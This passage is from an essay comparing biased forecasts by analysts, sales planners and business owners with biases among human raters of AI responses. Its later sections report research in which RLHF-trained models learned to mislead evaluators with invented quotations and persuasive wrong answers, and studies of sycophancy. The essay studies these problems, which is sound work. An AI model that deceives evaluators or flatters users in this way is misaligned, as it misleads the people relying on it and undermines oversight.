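MSE = b² + 100 − 8b.

The slope of this curve is 2b − 8, which is zero at b = 4. There the squared bias adds 16 and the access removes 32, so the MSE falls from 100 to 84. A little optimism is nearly free because its cost starts close to zero and grows with the square, while the access pays from the first unit. Past b = 4 each further unit costs more than it saves, and at b = 8 the analyst is back at 100. (The straight line is only a convenience. No amount of flattery would reduce the spread by 8 for ever.)

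The analyst who forecasts a single company most accurately is therefore deliberately biased. But over 100 companies with independent errors, that analyst's total would typically be off by about 408, compared with 100 for the unbiased analyst, because the bias of 4 per company adds up to 400.

A client who knows the analyst's bias can subtract 4 from each forecast and get more accurate figures than either analyst publishes. Only the spread of 68 remains, compared with 100 for the unbiased analyst, because the biased analyst has already gained access to managers. The correction works only while managers keep rewarding the published figure.

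Lim reports that individual analysts' forecasts fit the model's predictions, including predictable differences in optimism between kinds of analyst and kinds of company. He concludes that earlier researchers may have been too quick to call biased forecasts irrational or inaccurate. His point about irrationality seems right to me only in the narrow sense that the analyst's choice is sensible given what the analyst is trying to minimise.

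 The people who add up the forecasts are trying to minimise something else.

### Career rewards and beatable forecasts

Clients who can correct for a consistent bias have reason to value consistency over accuracy. Suppose one analyst's earnings forecasts are always 5 cents too low, while another's are 3 cents too high half the time and 3 cents too low the other half. The second analyst's errors are smaller, but clients can get the exact figure from the first by adding 5 cents.

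Hilary and Hsu, in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that analysts with more consistent errors moved share prices more, and that consistency mattered more than stated accuracy. Consistent analysts were also less likely to be demoted and more likely to win an All Star nomination, a prominent industry honour. The rewards for consistency were greater where institutional investors had a larger presence, which makes sense if professional investors are better at correcting for predictable errors.

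Hilary and Hsu also found that analysts deliberately publish forecasts that are too low, in order to be more consistent, even when this makes them less accurate. This seems to contradict the optimism Lim found, but the findings can both be true if managers prefer high forecasts early and low ones later. Two years before the results, a high forecast supports the share price, while in the last weeks a low one lets the company announce that it has beaten expectations.

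Researchers call this pattern the walk-down. In the version by Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), which van Binsbergen and colleagues summarise, analysts first forecast too high, then lower their forecasts as the announcement approaches and finish slightly too low. The company beats the final forecast and can then issue shares after the good news.

The averages from van Binsbergen and colleagues show the first part of the walk-down but not the last. Forecasts exceed actual earnings by less as the results get closer, but the gap is still 2.8 cents one quarter ahead. Forecasts may fall below the outcome only in the final weeks. Most companies could also beat their forecasts while the average error stays positive, if the few that miss do so by a lot.

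### Other explanations for the optimism

If Lim is right, making analysts less optimistic would also make them less informed. Other explanations imply no such trade-off, so it matters which explanation is true.

Analysts may be trying to minimize their average absolute error rather than the MSE. Forecasting the mean minimizes the MSE, but an analyst who wants the smallest average absolute error should forecast the median. Occasional large losses can pull the mean below the median. Consider a company that earns $2 a share in nine years out of ten and loses $3 in the tenth. Its mean is $1.50 and its median is $2. An analyst who always forecasts $2 has an average absolute error of 50 cents, against 90 cents for one who always forecasts $1.50. The first analyst is exactly right nine times out of ten, but the forecasts are still too high by an average of 50 cents, even though the analyst is neither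 flattering the company nor making a mistake.

This objection also affects the comparison with machine forecasts, because de Silva and Thesmar trained and scored their models on squared error. Some of the analysts' apparent bias could be the gap between a median and a mean. That gap could grow with the forecast horizon, as there is more time for something to go badly wrong. However, analysts still beat the machines at one year on squared error, which they may not have been trying to minimize.

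The upward skew could also come from which analysts publish. Suppose five analysts expect EPS of $1.00, $1.10, $1.20, $1.30 and $1.40, and the actual figure is $1.20. If the two most pessimistic analysts stay silent to avoid annoying the company, the median of the remaining three is $1.30. The published consensus is then 10 cents too high, even though every published forecast is honest. Van Binsbergen and colleagues cite work by Scherbina, who found that earnings tend to disappoint when more analysts stop revising their forecasts. De Silva and Thesmar's 45-day window excludes stale forecasts, but it can't recover forecasts that analysts never published.

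Finally, analysts may make mistakes. *Are Expectations Misled by Chance?* compares analysts whose quarterly forecasts a company had barely met with analysts whose forecasts it had barely missed. A difference of a cent either way is almost no evidence about the company's future, but the analysts whose forecasts had barely been met became more optimistic than the others, and their accuracy in the next quarter was significantly worse. The comparison is strongest if chance alone determines which forecasts are met, and it would be weakened if managers adjusted reported earnings to meet a forecast, as they sometimes can.

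Taipliadis (2024) found that analysts forecasting US companies' revenues respond asymmetrically to signals, and that the behavioural bias this reveals predicts forecast errors in data not used to estimate it.

Predictable errors aren't always mistakes in reasoning. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) examines earnings forecasts by machine-learning models, which are designed to accept some bias to avoid fitting quirks in past data. A rational forecaster who does the same will fail standard tests of rationality. Noise can also look like bias. If an analyst raises a forecast by 5 cents on a random impulse, the forecast ends up 5 cents too high, and the analyst appears to have overreacted to news. De Silva and Thesmar show in the published version of their paper that growing noise can reverse the result of a common test for over- and underreaction in this way.

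### What separates the explanations

Much of the obvious evidence fits all of these explanations. For example, Van Binsbergen and colleagues' measure shows more optimism about small and volatile companies. Access to managers is probably worth more at these companies, but they also have more large losses, more bad news to keep quiet about and more room for error.

The median error is more useful. If analysts minimise absolute error, outcomes should fall above and below their forecasts about equally often, at every horizon. Companies beating forecasts much more than half the time would contradict that assumption. Hilary and Hsu's evidence that analysts deliberately forecast low and gain from it also contradicts it. Lopsided earnings may therefore explain part of the long-range optimism, but they can't explain the low forecasts at the end of the walk-down.

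A researcher could test the silence explanation by looking at companies where every analyst keeps publishing. If silence is the whole cause, the optimism should disappear at those companies. It should remain if analysts are shading their numbers or making mistakes.

Lim's explanation predicts that analysts will be most optimistic where private access to companies is most valuable. Ye's preliminary study of 47 countries found some evidence against this. Analysts' private information contributed more to accuracy in developing economies, where companies disclose less, but analysts were systematically too pessimistic in less transparent markets. Whether analysts use optimism to gain access may depend on local institutions, or this motive may explain less than Lim's US evidence suggested.

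Noise is the best evidence that incentives don't fully explain analysts' forecast errors. A wish to please managers pushes forecasts in a particular direction, but it doesn't obviously explain why random scatter grows more than fivefold between one-year and three-year forecasts. De Silva and Thesmar point out that many standard theories of belief also get this wrong. Those theories assume that forecasters know the long-run average and fall back on it when predicting the distant future, which would make both bias and noise shrink with horizon.

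In De Silva and Thesmar's model, analysts fall back on a rough first guess that is based too heavily on current earnings and varies for no good reason. The harder the future is to predict, the more they rely on this guess. The researchers fitted the model to the growth of bias and noise, so its success there is unsurprising. But it also correctly predicted that analysts disagree more at longer horizons and that their forecasts are noisier for companies with more volatile earnings, neither of which was used to fit it.

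## What sales managers and demand planners add and distort

Sales managers and demand planners forecast how much of each of their company's products customers will buy, because factories and warehouses have to act before the orders arrive. They usually start from a figure that software calculates from past sales, then raise or lower it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes this process at a retailer and at makers of drugs, food and household products. People from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met, compared the software's figures with promotion plans, weather forecasts and customer news, and agreed on a final forecast. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their monthly forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14 percent for one group of products and 8 percent for another.

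Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 bottles of sunscreen. A planner who knows that a supermarket is about to run a promotion raises the forecast to 1,400, and 1,250 bottles sell. The planner's adjustment reduced the error from 250 bottles to 150 but turned an underestimate into an overestimate.

Companies that keep both figures give researchers a ready-made statistical benchmark, but it is often easier to beat than the machine-learning models in the research on analysts.

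### Upward and downward adjustments

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the four-company study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts. On average, adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they went in the wrong direction more often.

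The 2006 version gives figures for each direction. "Typical error" here is the median absolute error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 9.8% too low | 9.4% too high | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 14.0% too high | 2.2% too low | 20.7% | 15.7% |
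| Retailer, upward | about right | 39.2% too high | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 22.3% too high | 3.6% too low | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments resemble the sunscreen example. Planners were right that the software's figures were too low, and the typical error shrank, but they raised the figures about twice as far as they should have. The mean error, however, rose from 29.1 to 39.6 percent because of a few enormous upward adjustments. Mean squared error weights large misses heavily, so anyone who judges these planners by it would probably conclude that their upward adjustments made the forecasts worse.

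About half of the retailer's upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. Someone who wanted spare boxes on the shelf entered a high number, so part of the 39.2 percent reflected a wish for extra stock rather than an expectation of higher sales.

The downward adjustments look much better, although at the retailer this is partly because the software's forecasts were so poor. When staff lowered a forecast there, they cut the typical error from 25.0 to 20.9 percent, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given 14.7 percent. A weak benchmark makes people look well informed, as it can with analysts. At the manufacturers, the software was more accurate on this measure than repeating the previous period's sales, and the planners' downward adjustments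 improved on it further, so the evidence that planners had real knowledge is stronger there.

Manufacturers' larger upward adjustments were in the right direction 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for smaller-than-usual ones, which is little better than chance. Fildes and colleagues treat size as a sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was. If so, planners had some sense of when their information was reliable, but still made adjustments when it wasn't.

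### How much the adjusters know

A later reanalysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to the planners. It applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were again more harmful, and large downward ones were particularly useful. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

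Earlier work by Franses and Legerstee, described in *Managing Sales Forecasters* (De Bruijn and Franses, 2012), found a similar pattern in more than 30,000 forecasts at a Dutch drug company. Managers changed about 90 percent of the software's figures, 54 percent of the time upward. Data available beforehand predicted about 44 percent of the variation in the size of their changes. That part can't reflect new information about the future, and Franses and Legerstee attribute it mainly to habit. The managers' forecasts were no better than the software's, but combinations of the two were much more accurate than either. The managers may have known something useful but given it too much weight, although averaging two forecasts can also help just by cancelling some of the noise in each.

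Extra information can make a planner's promotion forecasts worse. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal note in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* that other departments send planners a lot of information with no predictive value, or none that anyone has established. A planner who knows that past promotions raised sales by 30 percent on average could simply add 30 percent. An enthusiastic note from marketing may distract the planner from that average even if it contains nothing specific to this promotion.

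De Bruijn and Franses studied 67 forecasters at a German drug company and found two groups that erred in different ways. In both, larger adjustments went with larger errors, but the link was about twice as strong in one group. That group also did worse when it adjusted downward, while the other did worse when it adjusted upward. Upward adjustments are the harmful ones on average, but a company that applied this rule to every forecaster would correct some of them in the wrong direction.

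The evidence that people add accuracy is weaker for demand planners than for analysts forecasting one year ahead, but the evidence of skew is about as strong. Fildes and colleagues also found in the reanalysis that correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, so some of the bias must have been predictable.

### What a high forecast buys

Some of this optimism may be innocent, but sales staff often have a reason to exaggerate. Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, studied a large drug company where product managers earned bonuses for sales. They expected higher forecasts to increase production, which would reduce the risk of running out. Over 48 months, forecasts for four example products exceeded actual sales by 16.2 percent on average.

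Four products are a small sample, and Scheele presumably chose them to illustrate the problem. Across all the company's sales units, 58 percent of forecasts were too high, and the bias was statistically significant in nearly half the units. In an internal survey, half the demand managers were dissatisfied with forecast accuracy. Of those, 70 percent blamed motivation and incentives, and 30 percent blamed a lack of skill.

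The inflated forecasts still rose and fell with actual demand, which standard economic theory does not predict. In that theory, sales staff who always gain from a higher number say whatever gets them the most stock, and production staff ignore them. Scheele's explanation, which builds on earlier experiments, is that people dislike lying and therefore exaggerate only moderately. Their forecasts remain useful to someone who knows roughly how much to subtract. A company could remove the exaggeration without making these managers any less informed, because it gained them only stock, whereas the optimism of Lim's analysts gained them access to information.

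In *The Folly of Forecasting* (2021), Brüggen, Grabner and Sedatole studied a maker of agricultural chemicals whose products shared a small number of active ingredients. Some of these ingredients were scarce, and planners had to ration them among products, so a sales manager who wanted a larger share had a reason to forecast higher sales. This motive was stronger for some products than for others, which allowed the researchers to compare them.

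During the study, the company changed its forecasting system. Sales managers had been giving one number per product, but now they had to separate predictable demand, such as repeat orders, from demand that depended on an event, such as bad weather or a competitor's move. A manager who used to enter 1,000 units might now enter 800 for regular customers and 200 that depended on a pest outbreak. According to an account of the study in SF Magazine, managers also had to give each event's probability, timing and expected effect. Events with at least a 90 percent chance counted in the official forecast. Production managers could see events with a 60 to 90 percent chance but left them out of production plans.

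The absolute error of the forecasts fell, mostly for products that were hard to forecast. The upward bias also fell, except for products that were short of production resources. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes could have contributed to the general improvement. Such changes less easily explain why the bias persisted for scarce products. If managers over-forecast only because they lost track of where demand came from, splitting the forecast should have reduced the bias for those products too.

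Scarcity could also produce the same result without exaggeration. If the company measured demand by its sales, an honest forecast for a product that ran out would look too high, because customers can't buy what the company hasn't made. SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014) describes the reverse trick, in which forecasters facing a shortage predict sales equal to the expected supply and appear perfectly accurate. A researcher would need records of unfilled orders to tell exaggeration from honest forecasts of demand the company failed to meet.

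### When the lean reverses

The same salesperson has a reason to forecast too low if managers use the forecast to set a sales target, because a low number makes the target easier to beat and the bonus easier to earn. SAS calls this "sandbagging" and the opposite "hedging," and jokingly advises salespeople to give high forecasts to supply planners and low ones to their own bosses.

This may be why surveys disagree about whether forecasters prefer to forecast too high or too low. Fildes and colleagues cite a US survey in which 70.4 percent of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a UK survey that found no preference. A correction estimated when forecasts determine stock could make the forecasts worse once they determine targets, even if the forecasters and their knowledge stay the same.

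Companies can use a forecast as a target without rewarding low numbers. Scheele describes a scheme that Gonik published in 1978, in which the forecast determines how the bonus depends on sales. For example, a company could pay £2 for each unit forecast, add £1 for each unit sold above the forecast, and deduct £3 for each unit by which sales fall short. If a salesperson sells 100 units, the bonus is as follows:

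| Forecast | Paid for the forecast | Adjustment | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | £160 | +£20 | £180 |
| 100 | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| 120 | £240 | −£60 | £180 |

An honest forecast pays best, and selling more still raises the bonus. When sales are uncertain, these particular rates reward forecasting the median.

Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker tested a different remedy in laboratory experiments, which Scheele's thesis reports in full. One participant played the sales department, learned something about market conditions and sent a forecast. Another played operations and decided how much to order. The sales player always earned a bonus for sales, but the penalty for forecast errors differed between versions. The researchers used the results to estimate how strongly people dislike lying and respond to penalties. They designed new penalties from those estimates and tried them on new participants,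 whose forecasts were close to truthful.

People who dislike lying already hold back from it, so they need a smaller penalty. A company that assumed its staff would say anything for a bonus might set the penalty too high and get forecasts that were too low. Such penalties are uncommon, according to SF Magazine, probably because companies fear they would divert sales managers' effort from selling to forecasting.

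### Mostly noise, until someone averages

Small businesses seldom have a demand planner, and the owner usually makes the forecast. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher worked with a US payments company to survey 6,594 firms between 2019 and 2024. They asked each firm to forecast its revenue through the payment platform over the next three months, then checked the forecasts against the platform's records. They paid for accuracy, usually $25 for a forecast within 10 percent of actual revenue. Only 18 percent of forecasts were that close, and forecasts were 16.3 percent too high on average.

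An earlier draft, *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2022), divided the squared error of forecasts made before any of the study's experiments into upward bias and noise. Upward bias made up 7.5 percent of the error, and noise, meaning everything other than the average bias, made up 92.5 percent.

Averaging 100 forecasts with independent errors, for instance to judge how small businesses as a whole will do, divides only the noise by 100:

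- noise: 92.5 / 100 = 0.925
- bias: 7.5
- bias as a share of what remains: 7.5 / (7.5 + 0.925) = 89 percent

Averaging removed more than nine-tenths of the squared error, and nearly all of the rest is bias. In the 2025 version, which covers all ten waves of the survey and measures errors slightly differently, bias is only 3.3 percent of squared error, which by the same calculation makes it 77 percent of the error left after averaging.

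It is generous to assume that firms' errors are independent. The average error ranged from 4 percent too high in one wave to 35 percent in another, partly because shocks such as the pandemic hit many firms at once. As with the analysts, averaging across firms does not cancel an error they share.

The effect of averaging also depends on whose forecasts are included. Among owners who made at least eight forecasts, a tenth forecast too low by an average of 37 percent or more, and another tenth forecast too high by an average of 51 percent or more. These differences between owners explained 30 percent of the variation in errors. Fitting a separate average to each of 457 firms would explain about 11 percent by chance even if no owner had a consistent bias, but most of the 30 percent looks real. Pessimistic and optimistic owners offset each other in an average across firms, but an average of one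 owner's forecasts keeps that owner's bias, which is counted as noise in the 92.5 percent figure.

The owners don't fit the other half of the pattern, because they were less accurate than a statistical benchmark. In the 2022 draft, predicting that each firm would repeat its last quarter's sales gave a squared error about 25% lower than the owners' forecasts, with almost no bias. The owners did worse even though they knew about upcoming orders, new products and the season.

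### Two remedies that change places

Bloom and colleagues ran randomised trials of four ways to improve the forecasts, and two had no measurable effect. Owners who practised on up to ten imaginary firms roughly halved their errors during the practice, but forecast their own revenue no better afterwards. Asking owners to think through good and bad scenarios first didn't help either.

The other two worked, but neither improvement lasted into later waves. In one, the researchers asked owners to look up their recent sales on the payment company's dashboard before forecasting. This cut the squared error by about 14 percent, mostly by reducing noise, though it also cut the average bias by about a third. In the other, the researchers varied the reward for accuracy from nothing to $400. Higher rewards reduced optimism but had no significant effect on squared error.

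The dashboard looks like the clear winner, but only for single forecasts. Applying the published estimates to the average of 100 independent forecasts gives a different ranking:

| Remedy | Fall in squared error, one forecast | Fall in squared error, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up recent sales | 14% | 41% |
| $400 reward | 2% | 60% |

The reward row assumes that a $400 reward lowers the average error from 10.9 to 3.3 percentage points and leaves the scatter unchanged. Both estimates of the change in bias are imprecise, so the true ranking could differ. The reward helps so much in the second column because most of the error there is bias. Anyone choosing between better information and better incentives for AI raters would need to know which column is closer to how they use the judgments.

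Rewards of just $25 to $50 cut the average bias by more than half, so owners could apparently have been more realistic all along. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners find optimism useful for motivating themselves, their employees or their investors. If so, anyone who needs the forecasts for another purpose inherits a bias that was useful to the owner.

### When overrides raise profit

A more accurate forecast helps a company only if it leads to more profitable decisions. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where software decided how much to stock. Letting merchants override the forecasts that went into the software raised profit by 4.92 percent on average, compared with leaving the forecasts unchanged. The experiment also confirmed that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily increase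 profit.

A forecast that is too high can help. Suppose a shop makes £6 on each part it sells and loses £2 on each one left over. Demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 parts and a standard deviation of 20. Each missed sale costs three times as much as each leftover part, so the best stock is about 113. The average cost of missed sales and leftovers is about £64 with a stock of 100 and £51 with 113. If the software orders exactly what the merchant forecasts, forecasting 113 instead of 100 saves the shop about £13 on average.

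Most inventory software would already allow for this. If it adds 13 to the merchant's forecast, an honest 100 produces the right stock of about 113, and an inflated 113 produces about 127, at an average cost of £61. The exaggeration then wastes most of the benefit of the safety stock. Fildes and colleagues make this objection to biased forecasts in general, since restocking systems are designed for unbiased ones. They recommend keeping the forecast separate from the stocking decision, so that staff who want a safety margin have to ask for it openly.

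The 4.92 percent is good evidence against taking the merchants out of the process. It is weaker evidence on whether any skew in their overrides was harmless, because the experiment compared overrides with no overrides, not with the same overrides corrected for bias. Corrected overrides might have earned more, or less if the skew was making up for a missing safety margin. The effect of the skew could also differ between departments of the same company, since a head office that adds up the shops' forecasts to decide how large a warehouse to build is in the same position as the insurer with 100 houses.

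## Judging whether AI raters follow the same pattern

Analysts and sales managers often benefit when a forecast is too high or too low, whereas a paid rater usually gains nothing when the longer or more flattering of two responses wins. Raters can still be biased for other reasons, but a remedy that works by changing a salesperson's incentives may do little to reduce that bias.

Raters also differ from forecasters in what they know and whether they learn the right answer. The last column below describes visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where voters write their own prompts.

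| | Equity analysts | Sales managers | Paid raters | Leaderboard voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Conversations with company managers | Customers' plans and promotions | Knowledge of the subject, if they have any | What they meant by the prompt |
| Stake in the answer | Access, commissions, career | Extra stock or an easier target | Usually none | Perhaps the pleasure of being right |
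| Contact with the truth | When the company reports | When the sales come in | Rare | Only if they check or use the answer |
| Who pays | A bank or broker | The company that uses the forecast | The developer, often through a vendor | Nobody |

Paid raters are less likely than analysts to have private information, because an automated judge can read the same two responses. Their advantage has to come from knowing the subject or checking the facts, so it depends on who they are and how much time they get.

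Feedback helps people correct themselves, though not completely. In a game from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants saw hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to trust an assistant's answer or look it up. They got feedback after every decision. In one version, the assistant hedged on five correct answers spread over the first 20 questions. Participants decided correctly 66 percent of the time in that early phase and 98 percent in the later rounds, when the assistant hedged only on wrong answers. In another version, the assistant was confidently wrong on five of the first 20 questions, and participants decided correctly 76 percent of the time early on and 86 percent later. Feedback corrected the effect of misplaced hedges better than that of misplaced confidence, and most raters get no such feedback.

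### How developers pay and check raters

Many developers hire raters through outside vendors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise public reports of low take-home pay, precarious contracts and vendors who charge far more than they pass on to raters. Public reporting on this work is patchy, so the clearest accounts of how it is paid and checked come from academic experiments with freelancers and crowdworkers.

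Raters paid a flat fee per comparison can double their hourly wage by halving the time they spend on each pair. The quickest things to judge are length, formatting and the opening lines, so we would expect these raters to favor responses that look good at a glance.

Checking raters against each other rewards them for guessing the expected label. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the shorter response is better, but expects 60 percent of other raters to choose the longer one. The rater should choose the shorter response if the developer rewards matches with a gold label, but the longer one if the developer rewards agreement with other raters. In the second case, the recorded preference is the opposite of what the rater believes.

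On a crowdwork platform, dismissal can mean being ineligible for the next job. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo admitted only workers whose previous customers had approved all of their work. Under such a rule, a single rejection makes a worker ineligible, which gives workers another reason to choose the label the customer seems to want. The researchers also included responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97 percent of the time. This check detects raters who aren't reading, but a rater can pass it and still miss every factual error in a fluent answer.

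A bonus for correct labels can be too small to matter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators up to three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Guessing by coin flip would earn an average of $2.25. In one version of the task, evaluators were right about 59 percent of the time, which would earn an average of $2.39, or 14 cents more than guessing, for up to three minutes of reading.

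For judging computer programs, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for answering "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program was correct could expect $5 from claiming full confidence. The team wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. The scheme encourages overconfidence, but it doesn't favor approval, because it pays the same for wrongly approving a program as for wrongly rejecting one.

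### Incentives, perception and taste

A rater who knows that the shorter answer is better may still choose the longer one because it pays more. Another may choose it because its mistakes are hard to spot, and a third may simply like long answers. All three record the same choice, but different changes would affect it. Better incentives should reduce a bias caused by pay, while more time, better tools or more expertise should reduce one caused by missed mistakes. A taste for long answers may remain after all these changes, and it may not be an error if users share it.

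Even modest rewards for accuracy made the small-business owners in Bloom and colleagues' study less optimistic. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, perception explains the evaluators' mistakes better than laziness does. The evaluators used the full three minutes even though guessing paid almost as well. When programs became harder to judge, they spent slightly longer on them and wrote more tests but still made more mistakes.

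*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from an AI and then rated 29,347 responses to their own prompts. Length, formatting and refusal wording were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities people had said they valued, such as factuality. The text measures were crude, so this comparison may understate how much factuality mattered. At least some of the preference for length was a taste people knew they had, rather than distraction by surface features, because participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

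### How accurate raters are

The study by Wen and colleagues is unusually useful because they had gold labels for every item. Before any feedback training, evaluators misjudged 41 to 43 percent of the answers about passages, where a coin flip would misjudge 50. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators of programs had ten minutes and could run the code, and they misjudged 31 percent. Raters clearly do better than chance, but not by much when the material is hard and time is short.

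The same study gives reason to worry that evaluators share errors. Their judgments of programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other. If correctness were all their judgments had in common, the correlation between two evaluators would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so something else accounts for most of their agreement. One possible explanation is that they ran similar simple tests, since their judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests. If so, most of them would wrongly accept a nearly correct program.

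Wen and colleagues then trained the models on a reward meant to resemble human approval and asked people to judge the new answers. For the passages, they tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Judgments wrong, before | Judgments wrong, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
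|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after its training, although the answers were hardly more correct, and their errors leaned more toward approving wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance because the model had become good at defending wrong answers with invented quotations and consistent arguments.

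In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model that can't find the right answer can only raise its score by arguing better. The researchers restored the full text for the Chatbot Arena version, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

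*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cutting text short is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check it. This justifies the experiment as a model of badly informed feedback, but the experiment still seems a poor guide to what well-resourced developers should expect. The critique has less effect on the evaluators' error rates before training and the finding that real people accepted the persuasive wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would misjudge answers from the repaired model.

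The rise from 49 to 72 percent is also some of the better evidence that training on human preferences can make answers more correct. Earlier, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reported that preference-based training reduced factual errors in answers to questions. Human annotators counted those errors, so the result depends on their noticing errors equally well in both sets of answers. Neither experiment shows that human feedback works better than a cheaper signal, such as an AI judge's choices. That comparison would be needed to show that raters have an information advantage like the analysts'.

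### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence of skew comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

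This comes close to estimating a rater's discrimination and skew in one equation. But GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, and it could have made some of the same mistakes as the crowdworkers. If it missed errors in agreeable answers, the estimates would make raters look better than they are.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected a user's mistaken belief and a persuasive response that endorsed it. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The user was imaginary, so the raters had no reason to flatter anyone, and they probably made most of their mistakes because they couldn't tell which response was right.

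*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with larger samples and a stricter definition of sycophancy. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so an AI grader judged both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader's verdicts matched human ones on about 92 percent of test items. The paper compared HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

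| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less | More agreeable response's wins when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the effect weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is what accurate raters would produce. The clearest sign of skew is in Chatbot Arena, where the margin was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a self-serving account of a quarrel. The margin for such claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

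The 2026 results make it hard to argue that human raters in general prefer flattery. They fit a narrower claim, that some groups prefer it on some subjects under some instructions. A small average preference can still matter, because training can amplify it, and because a model that raters reward for agreeing with mostly valid claims may learn to agree with invalid ones too.

Ratings from users may be more skewed than ratings from hired raters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

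### Confident answers and hedged ones

Hosking and colleagues asked models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

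In this case raters preferred a confident tone, and the tone also changed their judgment of the facts, so it isn't clear that asking them to "focus on accuracy" would help. The researchers knew their hypothesis when they made the expert labels, which is a weakness, but it would be surprising if they had produced the reversal on cautious responses by accident.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found a related pattern in four datasets that developers used to train a public reward model. Raters chose hedged responses, such as those with "I think" or "perhaps", 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones. They also slightly preferred plain responses to emphatic ones, so they seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked certainty. One of the four datasets is synthetic. The paper also didn't check whether hedged answers were wrong more often. If they were, avoiding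 them would partly reflect good judgment.

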